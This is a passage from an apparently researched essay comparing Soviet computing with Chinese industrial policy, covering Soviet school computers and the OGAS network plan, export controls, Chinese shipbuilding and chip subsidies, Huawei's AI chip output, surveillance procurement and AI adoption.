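Low output also held back quality. Most chips in a new production run are defective, and engineers learn the causes by examining the rejects. A factory that makes thousands of chips may take years to find faults that one making millions would find quickly. Soviet designers often had to split a processor across several simpler chips because their factories could not reliably make it on one.

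### Personal computers for schools

In the 1980s Soviet leaders tried to spread computers to the whole population. In January 1985 the Politburo approved a national computing programme that included plans for up to 10 million personal computers for schools over the following decade. Ninth-grade pupils had to take a computer course from that autumn, but nearly all schools lacked computers and taught a "computerless" version.

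The main Soviet personal computer, the Agat, was a copy of the Apple II that ran 15 to 30 percent slower than the original and often broke down. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985), Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, wrote that the country made only "dozens" of personal computers a year, while his colleague Andrei Yershov expected schools to receive more than 1,300 Agats in 1985. CIA analysts thought that a few thousand were due for delivery in all. IBM sold 1.5 million personal computers in 1984, far more than even the highest of these estimates.

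Gorbachev's government later set a target of 1.1 million personal computers by 1990, almost half of them for schools. A factory in Minsk began making copies of the IBM PC in 1986 and had sold about 130,000 by 1997. Other factories made other models, but the programme had started with almost no industry to support it. The schools also lacked trained teachers and had no one to repair the machines. Few factory managers wanted personal computers, although industry was supposed to gain most from them.

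### Computers that managers did not want

From 1966 the government tried to computerize the management of every part of the economy, and it expected to spend 24.5 billion roubles on computing over the next 20 years. By the end of 1985, 3,672 automated management systems were in place, covering 8.4 percent of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises, according to the CIA's study of enterprise computing.

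That percentage is probably too high, because the 3,672 systems include some that belonged to regional bodies and some that only processed data. A narrower count in the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) gives 1,523 enterprise management systems for 1971–85. The government had installed only about 400 systems of all kinds before 1971. Even if all of those had been in factories, fewer than 5 percent of enterprises would have had a system. Large enterprises were more likely to have one than small ones. On the wider definition, about a third of those with more than 500 employees did.

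The narrower count also shows how many systems of each kind the government installed in each five-year period.

| | 1971–75 | 1976–80 | 1981–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of technical processes | 564 | 1,306 | 2,611 |
| Management of enterprises | 838 | 389 | 296 |

Process-control systems, which regulate things like furnaces and chemical reactions, spread while management systems declined. Both relied on the same computer industry, so poor equipment can't fully explain the difference. Management systems recorded what a factory had in stock and how much it could produce, and managers had good reason to hide that information from their ministries.

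Soviet managers asked for more materials than they needed because supplies were always short. Accurate computer records would have exposed the padding, while false entries would have spoiled every other calculation that used them. Managers also gained little from reporting accurately. The Barnaul Radio Factory had one of the best-known computer systems in the country, yet its ministry kept cutting the factory's requests even when accurate computer reports supported them. Installing a system also disrupted production, and any hidden capacity it revealed could set off the ratchet effect.

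Even accurate systems were of limited use in a planned economy. A television factory in Lviv could track its production to the minute, but its supply plans were precise only to within three or four months, and it lost almost as much working time as before. Factories had to request metals 125 days before the start of the year but usually learned their full orders only about a month before it, so their computers had to calculate from guesses about those orders.

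Equipment was also a serious obstacle. The most common mainframes broke down about once a week. But in the mid-1980s, when computers were still scarce, Moiseyev reported that organizations used the ones they had at less than half of capacity. By then, users no longer named hardware and software as their main concern.

### Why was OGAS never built?

The most ambitious plan was to link the country's computers into one network and use it to run the economy. In 1959 a military engineer, Anatoly Kitov, proposed connecting computers at large factories and government agencies, but Khrushchev never supported the idea, according to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020). Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, developed the idea into a far larger scheme known by its Russian initials as OGAS. Factories would send data to computer centres, which would pass it up to Moscow, and planners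 would then calculate the best plan for the whole country.

Soviet analysts calculated that the network would need 200 regional centres, 2,500 centres for branches of industry and 22,000 others, which was more than four centres for every computer in operation in 1970. The government had founded the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow in 1963 to develop computerized planning. The institute got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local school, and its first network connected two machines.

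Officials also fought over Glushkov's proposed computer network, OGAS, because whoever ran it would have known more about the economy than anyone else. The Central Statistical Administration, which collected economic data, and the State Planning Committee, which wrote the plans, both wanted to control it. The ministries feared losing influence, according to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*. When the Politburo considered Glushkov's plan in 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. A Party congress endorsed OGAS in principle the next year, but ministries and factories mostly built their own separate systems.

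In the mid-1960s, economists asked the Ministry of Defence to let civilians share a network the armed forces were already building. According to the historian Slava Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), the ministry replied that it was getting as much money as it asked for and the economists were getting none, so "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

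Gerovitch argues that officials at every level resisted the network because computerized decision-making threatened their place in the hierarchy. They rarely rejected the plans outright, but reviewed, revised and reorganized them until the reform stopped. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, the media scholar Benjamin Peters compares the Soviet project with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which began operating in 1969. He argues that American researchers had government money and worked together, while Soviet institutions competed with one another without restraint.

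The two scholars describe similar obstruction but explain it differently. In *Ruling the World* (2009), Gerovitch blames the "hierarchical apparatus of power". Peters told Stephen Hutchings in *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* that the Soviet state was a hierarchy in principle but a "heterarchy" in practice, a system with several centres of power and no settled order among them. His account fits the quarrels between agencies better, because in a working hierarchy the Politburo could have ended them with an order. It had done so for the atomic bomb, though not for the Moon rocket.

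But the comparison with ARPANET exaggerates the Soviet failure. ARPANET's designers only wanted research groups to share computers, whereas Glushkov wanted to reorganize an entire economy. A similar plan for the United States would surely have failed too. Soviet engineers did build smaller networks, including an impressive local one at the Estonian Academy of Sciences.

OGAS would probably have disappointed its supporters even if the ministries had cooperated, because it would have collected the same distorted figures already spoiling the factory systems. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow, an American economist advising the White House, doubted that anyone knew how to make good use of the mass of data Soviet planners collected.

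Other Americans were much more impressed. A CIA task force warned that computerized planning might help the Soviet Union overtake the West. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, wrote in October 1962 that the Soviet Union might have "a radically new production technology" by 1970. He added that if the United States kept neglecting the field, "we are finished." Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see the results. The only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant. The task force had treated the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists as government policy and assumed that the policy was already working.

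### Export controls, secrecy and the military

Western governments deliberately made it harder for the Soviet Union to catch up. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export restrictions through a committee called COCOM. In the early 1970s its rules kept Soviet buyers from acquiring equipment to mass-produce integrated circuits, the chips that newer computers depended on. By 1985 COCOM had lifted its restrictions on simple 8-bit personal computers, but it still restricted more powerful ones and the machinery to make their chips.

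These controls almost certainly widened the gap. CIA analysts thought a complete Western plant or detailed production know-how could close a particular gap, at least for a time. But the Yerevan plant got past the export controls and still performed badly, and controls don't explain the idle computers or the lack of repair services. Soviet engineers also obtained many designs legally or by theft, and their copies of American microprocessors usually appeared four to seven years after the originals. COCOM was in place for almost the whole history of Soviet computing, so there is no earlier period without controls to show how fast the industry would otherwise have grown.

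Secrecy also held back Soviet computing. Institutes working on anything with a military use kept their results from each other, so programmers at different sites repeatedly wrote the same software. Some military projects ran late because too few experienced programmers had security clearance.

The Party also feared what citizens might do with computers. A personal computer with a printer could have transformed samizdat, the underground publishing of banned texts, at a time when the state closely controlled even copying machines. Some officials preferred large shared mainframes because they were easier to supervise. This fear helps explain why few homes had computers, but it is a less convincing explanation for the lag in industry. Soviet factories made only small numbers of basic pocket calculators, which engineers badly needed and which did not threaten the state's control of information.

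Military projects got the best components first, and the armed forces mostly got the computers they needed. CIA analysts found that computer technology rarely delayed a particular weapon. Soviet missile designers made up for unreliable electronics by putting three computers on board instead of one, and no test flight had failed because of the computers. Soviet industry also built five to ten Elbrus computers a year, about as many as the American firm Cray sold of its much faster supercomputers. Only the most demanding tasks, such as missile defence, seem to have suffered seriously from the lack of fast machines.

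The Soviet Union gave priority to the military, which produced small numbers of adequate computers but no mass market. Military demand also helped start the American chip industry, and the US government bought nearly all of the first American integrated circuits in the early 1960s. American manufacturers then found civilian customers. By the mid-1980s defence accounted for only about 3 percent of the chips made in the West, and civilian sales paid for the experience that made chips cheap and reliable.

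### Which causes would remain in a market economy?

An authoritarian government that lets firms compete would avoid some of these problems but could keep others.

| Cause | Under authoritarian rule with a market economy |
|---|---|
| Output targets and suppliers that customers can't replace | Mostly disappear where firms compete and can fail |
| Managers hiding capacity from planners | Mostly disappears, though firms may still deceive officials who hand out subsidies |
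| Rivalry among government agencies | Remains in projects that the state runs, as it can in a democracy |
| Secrecy | Remains, especially in military work |
| Fear of free information | Remains, but the state may filter a technology instead of withholding it |
| Foreign export controls | Depend mainly on relations with other countries |
| Military priority | Does less harm if civilian customers also create a large market |

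The causes that best explain the poor results at Yerevan and in factory management largely disappear without central planning. Computing, like steel, is therefore stronger evidence against central planning than against authoritarian rule.

South Korea's experience supports this reading. The country was still under authoritarian rule in 1983, when Samsung, a private company, began making advanced memory chips with technology licensed from the American firm Micron. Samsung had a working 64-kilobit chip by the end of that year and a 256-kilobit chip in 1984. Soviet factories had been making memory chips for years before Samsung started, but the CIA did not expect them to start producing 256-kilobit chips until the late 1980s. South Korea's government helped its large companies with cheap credit, but Samsung had to sell its chips abroad against American and Japanese competitors. Samsung could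 also buy Western equipment that COCOM denied to Soviet factories, so this comparison can't separate the effect of competition from that of access to foreign technology.

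## What has Chinese industrial policy achieved?

South Korea showed that firms under an authoritarian government could catch up in chips if they had to compete. China combines authoritarian government and competition on a much larger scale. Its government steers competing firms through industrial policy, which includes subsidies, cheap loans, state purchases and protection for chosen industries. Economists have found large increases in output but little sign that subsidies made firms more productive.

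### How much of it is command?

The central government names the industries it wants to grow. In May 2015 it launched Made in China 2025, a programme that chose ten, including information technology, robots, ships and farm machinery. Provinces then choose their own priorities. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) counts 12 provinces that gave shipbuilding special status in their plans for 2006–10, and 16 in the next plan period. Local officials offer companies cheap land and tax breaks, state banks lend to them at below-market rates, and state investment funds buy their shares. Government agencies and state-owned firms also buy the companies' products.

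*Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), estimates that China's cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land cost about 4 percent of GDP a year. The estimate is based on land registry data and the accounts of listed companies. Other estimates range from 1.7 to 5 percent, partly because nobody publishes a full account of the support.

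Most of these tools are incentives, and a company can turn down a subsidy or take it and carry on as before. In *China's Approach to AI* (2026), the media scholar Haiqing Yu quotes an official slogan for this arrangement, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state does give orders when it wants to. It has, for example, forbidden large technology companies to buy certain foreign chips and closed whole lines of business within days. But it doesn't tell each AI company how many models to produce.

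The companies compete fiercely. When ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao AI model by 99 percent in May 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces drive China's progress in AI as much as state direction does. More than 30 provincial governments back rival AI companies, each hoping to claim credit for the next success. In its AI plan, Anhui province cites competition with other regions as its reason for investing and does not cite Beijing's strategy in the same way.

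Rivalry among provinces has an advantage over central planning in that a founder rejected by one city can try another, but it also encourages officials to copy each other. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, which summarizes work by the economists Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, reports that firms have lower revenue, profits and productivity in cities that imitate other cities' industrial policies. This may be because weak cities are more likely to imitate, but it makes sense that the tenth city to subsidize an industry gets less from it than the first.

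### Soviet machines and Soviet training

The Chinese state had much more control over industry in the 1950s, when it owned the factories and set their output. The Soviet Union agreed to help it build huge industrial complexes known as the 156 Projects, though the final number was 139. Together they cost about 45 percent of China's 1949 GDP. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) followed the programme's 304 steel plants for four decades.

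Each plant was supposed to receive modern Soviet machinery and about three years of training from Soviet experts. But deliveries ran late, and in July 1960 the Soviet government suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped the shipments. By then 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 had only the machinery, and 115 had neither and went on using older Chinese equipment.

Accidents largely decided which plants received Soviet machines and training. Plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The Soviet instructors then arrived late, partly because their interpreters were slow to learn Chinese, and trained only the workers at Baotou before the Soviet government called them home. Giorcelli and Li found that plants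 that received both machines and training, only machines, or neither had been similar in size, output and productivity beforehand, so later differences between them are good evidence of the effects of the machines and training.

| Effect on steel output | First years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery, compared with no Soviet help | 12.0% higher after 7 years | No clear difference | No clear difference |
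| Machinery and training, compared with machinery only | 7.9% higher after 2 years | 19.1% higher | 48.7% higher |

Productivity followed the same pattern, and after 40 years it was 46.4 percent higher in plants that received training than in those that received only machinery. Trained engineers developed new steelmaking processes and replaced the Soviet equipment when it became obsolete. After China began opening to trade in 1978, their plants also sold more high-quality steel abroad, and the productivity gap widened further.

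These figures come from annual reports that the Steel Association compiled. For much of the period, China had a command economy in which plant managers had reasons to exaggerate. But the reports were for internal use, and other people in the industry checked them. Chinese leaders also had little wish to credit Soviet help after the two countries fell out.

The results fit Ding's emphasis on engineers better than either the command view or the market view. A government ordered the machines and the training together, and the training brought benefits for decades even without a market. However, all 304 plants belonged to the state, so the study can't show whether private firms would have done better. Chinese planning was also looser than Soviet planning. These plants bought 15 to 26 percent of their inputs independently, and a network of more than 2,200 suppliers protected them from the shortages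 that ruined the memory factory in Yerevan.

### Shipbuilding

Fifty years later the government set out to lead the world in shipbuilding, using subsidies rather than commands. Around 2000, China built less than 10 percent of the world's ships. A 2006 plan called for annual production of 15 million deadweight tons by 2010 and 22 million by 2015, and shipyards met both targets several years early. China overtook Japan and South Korea within a few years.

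The government didn't publish what it spent, so Barwick and colleagues inferred it. They used data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 to estimate the costs that would explain how much each yard built and invested, and whether new yards opened. If costs seemed to fall after the policy began and nothing else explained the drop, they treated it as a subsidy. They then simulated the industry without the subsidies. With this method, they could mistake another cause of falling costs for government support, but they saw no other practical way to measure that support.

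They estimate that the subsidies came to $91 billion. The policy raised investment by 140 percent, the number of new yards by 120 percent, and China's share of the world market by more than 40 percent. About 70 percent of the expansion was business taken from Japanese and South Korean builders. But each dollar of subsidy added only 18 cents to the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders.

Much of the waste came from paying firms to enter the industry. Subsidies for new yards, such as cheap land, made up 69 percent of the money and attracted many small, inefficient builders. When ship prices collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis, many of those yards stood idle. Subsidies for production and investment worked better because large, efficient yards could make more use of them. The government later stopped new firms from entering and gave priority to yards on a "White List". This raised the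 return on the subsidies, although the officials who chose the yards favoured state-owned companies over some more efficient ones.

Profit may be the wrong standard for this policy. Barwick and colleagues roughly estimate that the extra ships cut freight rates by 6 percent and added $144 billion a year to China's trade, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. The two dollar figures can't be compared directly, because extra trade isn't the same as extra income. Some of the yards also build warships, and military production grew severalfold in the same period, so a government that wanted a bigger navy might consider the money well spent.

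### Did subsidies make firms more productive?

A country can produce more by using more workers, machines and materials, or by getting more out of the ones it has. Economists call the second a rise in total factor productivity. If a government pays for a second shipyard identical to the first, output doubles and productivity stays the same. China's solar panel industry and high-speed railways show how much the state can get built, but their size is little evidence of efficiency.

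In *Picking Winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) examined the direct subsidies that listed Chinese companies have had to disclose since 2007. The total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. Less productive firms tended to receive more, and their productivity tended to grow more slowly afterwards. Even subsidies for research or new equipment brought no visible improvement. Firms that received subsidies did employ more people, which may have been what some local officials wanted.

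This does not prove that subsidies harm firms, because officials may give money to struggling companies whose productivity would have fallen anyway. The figures also count only direct payments and leave out cheap loans and land. But the pattern suggests that the government does not reliably identify the best firms.

Companies can also meet a programme's formal requirements without doing what the government hoped. Branstetter and colleagues cite research on a tax cut for firms whose spending on research and development (R&D) passed a threshold. A substantial part of the reported increase in R&D was other spending that firms had relabelled. Soviet managers misled planners for similar reasons, although these Chinese companies did it to pay less tax.

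Made in China 2025 was more focused, and foreign governments saw it as a serious threat. In *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (2022), Branstetter and Li tested whether it helped the firms it targeted. The government never published a list of these firms, so Branstetter and Li searched the annual reports of 3,486 listed companies and found 1,120 that mentioned the programme. They compared the manufacturers among these 1,120 with other listed manufacturers, before and after the programme began. If productivity rose by 8 percent among manufacturers that mentioned the programme and by 7 percent among the others, for example, they would attribute only 1 percentage point to the programme.

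Firms targeted by Made in China 2025 received more innovation subsidies, but Branstetter and Li found little evidence that their patents, productivity or profits improved as a result. Stanford SCCEI's *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?* reports that in the version of the study published in 2024, R&D rose relative to sales, but patents and productivity still showed no clear gain.

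This evidence is not enough to call the programme a failure. The comparison firms received just as much government money in total, so the test mostly shows that earmarking more of it for innovation made little difference. The main data also end in 2018, at most four years after a firm joined. Electric cars were among the ten target industries, and most of their growth came after 2018. By 2023 China exported more cars than any other country.

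Garcia-Macia and colleagues at the IMF estimate that industrial policy lowers total factor productivity across China's economy by about 1.2 percent. Suppose a worker produces $60,000 a year in a subsidized factory but could produce $80,000 in an unsubsidized one. If the subsidy keeps the worker in the first factory, the country loses $20,000 in output a year. The estimate adds up such losses across firms. The economists found that subsidies lead to too much production, while trade barriers and regulations lead to too little.

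A loss of 1.2 percent is modest for an economy that grew by several percent a year, so bad industrial policy didn't prevent China's rise. The estimate covers how firms allocate workers and capital, and it would not capture skills that pay off only many years later, like those of the Soviet-trained steelworkers. The costs have not deterred Chinese leaders. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a 2026 report for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes state intervention as broader now than under Made in China 2025.

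### Chip funds, failed factories and corruption

Semiconductors are a harder test than ships, because money alone can't buy the skill to make them. In 2014 the central government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, to buy stakes in chip companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or close to $100 billion in all. Cities and provinces added their own funds.

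Some of the money went to people with no experience in the chip industry. The best-known case is Hongxin, a company that began in Wuhan in 2017 with plans to invest 128 billion yuan in an advanced factory. Its founders won the support of a district government and hired a former senior executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The factory never went into commercial production. The money ran out, the district took over the company in 2020, and the staff lost their jobs the next year.

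Corruption reached the top of the chip industry. In 2022 the Communist Party's investigators opened cases against Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and several other executives connected to it. Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in 2025. His group had borrowed heavily to buy other companies and defaulted on its bonds in 2020.

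But Tsinghua Unigroup had also founded Yangtze Memory, which became a serious competitor in flash memory, the kind that stores files in phones. The city of Hefei helped finance ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), now China's largest memory manufacturer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes industrial policy, says that failures in Chinese semiconductors greatly outnumber successes. That is probably true, but a few large manufacturers can supply most of a country's chips, so the number of failures matters less than whether the successes justify the total spending. No one has weighed the costs and benefits for chips, as Barwick and colleagues did for ships.

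### Two governments limit the same chips

The United States has tried to keep China from catching up in chips. In October 2022 it barred the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making advanced chips. It later extended the ban to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to an AI processor and feed it data. The Netherlands has also refused to let the company ASML sell China its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon.

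Washington has since allowed some sales again, approving nearly 900,000 AI chips for China within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that these included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million, and it is not clear how many of the approved chips arrived.

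One reason for doubt is that Beijing also restricts these purchases. In September 2025 it barred large Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia chips, which *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* interprets as confidence in China's own industry. Yu writes that procurement rules and informal guidance also push state-linked data centres toward Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's share of the Chinese market fell to zero.

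Economists call this the infant-industry argument. A new manufacturer needs customers to improve, but customers prefer the better foreign product, so the government removes that choice for a while. The policy has given domestic suppliers more customers. By July 2026, these suppliers had more than half of China's AI chip market, though Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

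With this policy, the state is slowing down Chinese AI companies in the short run. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), lists Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia among the main handicaps of Chinese AI labs, and expects domestic chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. A government that mainly wanted better AI quickly would let its companies buy every foreign chip they could get, but Beijing seems to care more about not depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

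It is hard to tell how much of Huawei's results to attribute to Chinese policy, because the American government intervenes too. American export controls hold Huawei back by denying it equipment and memory, but they also help it by keeping its strongest competitor out of the Chinese market.

### How many AI chips does China make?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The type of memory in each chip shows how much of this production still depends on foreign parts.

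| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Main source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, but slower than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

By these figures, about a third of the chips contain foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only 240,000 chips, or 16 percent, combine Huawei's design with Chinese HBM.

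The chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's more recent B300 is nearly seven times as powerful as the Ascend 950 on paper, though it probably costs about twice as much. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. An Institute for Progress estimate, cited by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's output of AI computing capacity even lower, at 1 to 2 percent of the United States' output.

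Including other Chinese designers wouldn't change the total much. Cambricon, one of the largest, hopes to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that the company faces the same shortages of memory and factory capacity. The American export licences could add much more. If all 879,868 approved chips reached China and each matched an H100, they would provide as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes this year.

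China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to work without the most advanced lithography machines. It can still print fairly small circuits by exposing each layer several times, but this takes longer and causes more defects. If defects fall at random, the share of chips that have none is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Take D = 0.3 as an illustration. A piece of silicon of 6.65 square centimetres, the size of those in Huawei's 910C, would then work about 14 percent of the time, while one of 4 square centimetres, as in the 950, would work about 30 percent of the time. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the pieces smaller in its newer chip, at some cost in performance. SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips.

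Factory capacity is growing. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough to stop being the main obstacle to Ascend production. The worst shortage is now in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

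Huawei partly compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips to work almost as one computer, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

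Whether this record is good depends on what it is compared with. Twelve years after the Big Fund began, China is still far from matching the United States and its allies in chipmaking, despite a clear target, plenty of money and strong political will. But the Soviet Union never produced chips so close to the best Western ones in such numbers, and few countries, democratic or authoritarian, could make an AI processor with mostly domestic parts. Chipmaking depends on thousands of suppliers and on practice at high volume, which makes it more like Soviet computing than like building the atomic bomb. China has competing firms and a large civilian market, which Soviet factories lacked.

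### Data centres without customers

Chinese officials could expand data centres much faster than chip production because local governments know how to organize construction. In 2022 the central government launched East Data, West Computing, a project to put data centres in regions such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheap. After the release of ChatGPT set off a boom in AI, local governments and companies announced hundreds of new centres.

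Many of the new data centres had few users. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited reports in the Chinese press that up to 80 percent of the newly built computing capacity stood idle. This is a rough figure from journalists and people in the industry, and demand for AI chips has risen quickly since. But these centres stood idle while Chinese AI companies were complaining of having too little compute.

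The explanation is that compute is of limited use if it is the wrong kind or in the wrong place. Training a large model requires thousands of identical chips with fast connections, but some of the new centres had mixed or poorly connected equipment. Answering users' questions requires data centres fairly close to the users, but many of the new ones were far from the big cities. Some investors had little experience with AI and mainly wanted subsidized land and electricity, while local officials wanted projects that would show up in their growth figures.

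Xi Jinping criticized this behaviour in July 2025, when he asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. As with shipyards earlier, the central government named an industry and local governments rushed to support it, creating a lot of capacity that nobody had coordinated. This was a new form of Hayek's knowledge problem, because local officials could easily see how many servers they had installed but not what AI developers needed.

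### The police as a customer

The Chinese state helped facial-recognition companies by buying from them. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examined 9,267 episodes of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 and almost three million government purchasing contracts. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology. Places that had bought more of it went on to have fewer protests when conditions favoured protest.

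Firms that won a facial-recognition contract also gained, producing about 49 percent more software in the following two years than they had before. Some of the new software was for commercial customers, and the firms became more likely to export.

A police contract can bring a firm data as well as money and prestige. Facial recognition systems are trained on huge numbers of images, and the police have surveillance footage and files that identify people. In a related study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared contracts in cities with many surveillance cameras to those in cities with few. Firms with access to more data later wrote more commercial software, which suggests that the data helped them, not just the payment.

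Chinese companies now lead the export market for facial-recognition technology. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman collected data on 1,636 international deals made between 2008 and 2021, in which China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57. The economists attribute part of this advantage to the Chinese state's demand for surveillance and to the data it shared with companies.

This is the best evidence for an authoritarian advantage in AI, because it concerns a practice that stems from authoritarian rule itself. A democratic government could also hire such firms and share data with them, but courts, privacy laws and voters would make it harder. The advantage probably doesn't extend to every kind of AI, because police files are much more useful for training a system to recognize faces than for training one to write software or design drugs.

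### The crackdown on technology companies

The Chinese government has also used its power to hurt companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later they halted the share offering of Ant Group, his payments company, which would have raised at least $34 billion. In 2021 the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power and ordered app stores to remove Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing service. It also banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry.

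Some of these measures had reasonable aims. Alibaba, for example, had pressured merchants not to sell through its rivals. Democratic governments also brought cases against large technology companies in those years, but the Chinese measures came faster and with less warning, and the companies had little chance to contest them.

Investors reacted by selling shares in Chinese technology companies, which lost more than a trillion dollars in market value. Alibaba's shares fell by about 80 percent between October 2020 and October 2022. Rising interest rates, which hurt technology shares everywhere in 2022, also contributed to the losses, as did pandemic restrictions that slowed China's economy.

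The effect on new companies is harder to measure. The Chinese data provider IT Juzi counted about 51,000 start-ups founded in 2018 and only about 1,200 in 2023, according to the Financial Times. The real decline was surely smaller, because such databases often miss young companies until they raise money. Venture investment had already fallen sharply in 2019, before the crackdown. These numbers are consistent with serious damage, but they don't show how much of it the crackdown caused.

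The crackdown did not stop China from producing strong AI companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, and DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and was not one of the state's chosen champions. Some Chinese commentators argue that the crackdown moved talent and money from shopping apps into chips and AI. That may be partly true, but the government could have supported chips and AI without frightening founders in other fields.

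In February 2025 Xi invited Ma and other business leaders to a public meeting and encouraged them to expand. Wang thinks the heads of Chinese AI labs still cannot forget what happened to Ma. Rulers who feared the internet in the 1990s had the same trouble reassuring investors. Chinese founders still have no independent court to turn to if the leadership changes its mind again.

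## Is AI spreading faster in China or the United States?

The crackdown didn't stop Chinese founders from building strong AI models, but models do little for an economy until people and firms use them. Jeffrey Ding expected China to struggle with adoption. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he told the US Senate's intelligence committee that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so most assessments of its power in AI were too high.

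### How Ding measured the deficit

Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted these into two groups. The first covers innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce something new, with indicators such as the quality of its top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The second covers diffusion capacity, with indicators associated with wide use of technology, such as how closely businesses and universities work together. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group, so a lower average is better.

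| | Innovation capacity | Diffusion capacity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

The United States also does worse on diffusion, though its drop is smaller than China's. This may be partly because large countries have more universities and companies to choose from, which gives them an advantage in any comparison of the top three. Size would also explain part of China's drop, as would its much lower average income.

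China was also well behind on Ding's other measures. In 2018 the average adoption rate for cloud computing (renting computing power and software over the internet) was over 85 percent among American firms and less than half that among Chinese firms. China ranked 83rd in the world on a 2017 index of access to and use of digital technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2020–21 only 29 Chinese universities employed anyone who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. Ding acknowledged that China had spread some technologies very successfully, including mobile payments and high-speed rail.

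Most of these figures date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. In 2023, Ding repeated an earlier claim that China trailed its competitors in large language models by "years, not months", but by September 2026 most of the experts VandeHei consulted put the gap at about half a year. That mistake was about innovation rather than diffusion. If Chinese models have improved faster than Chinese firms have adopted them, the diffusion deficit has grown.

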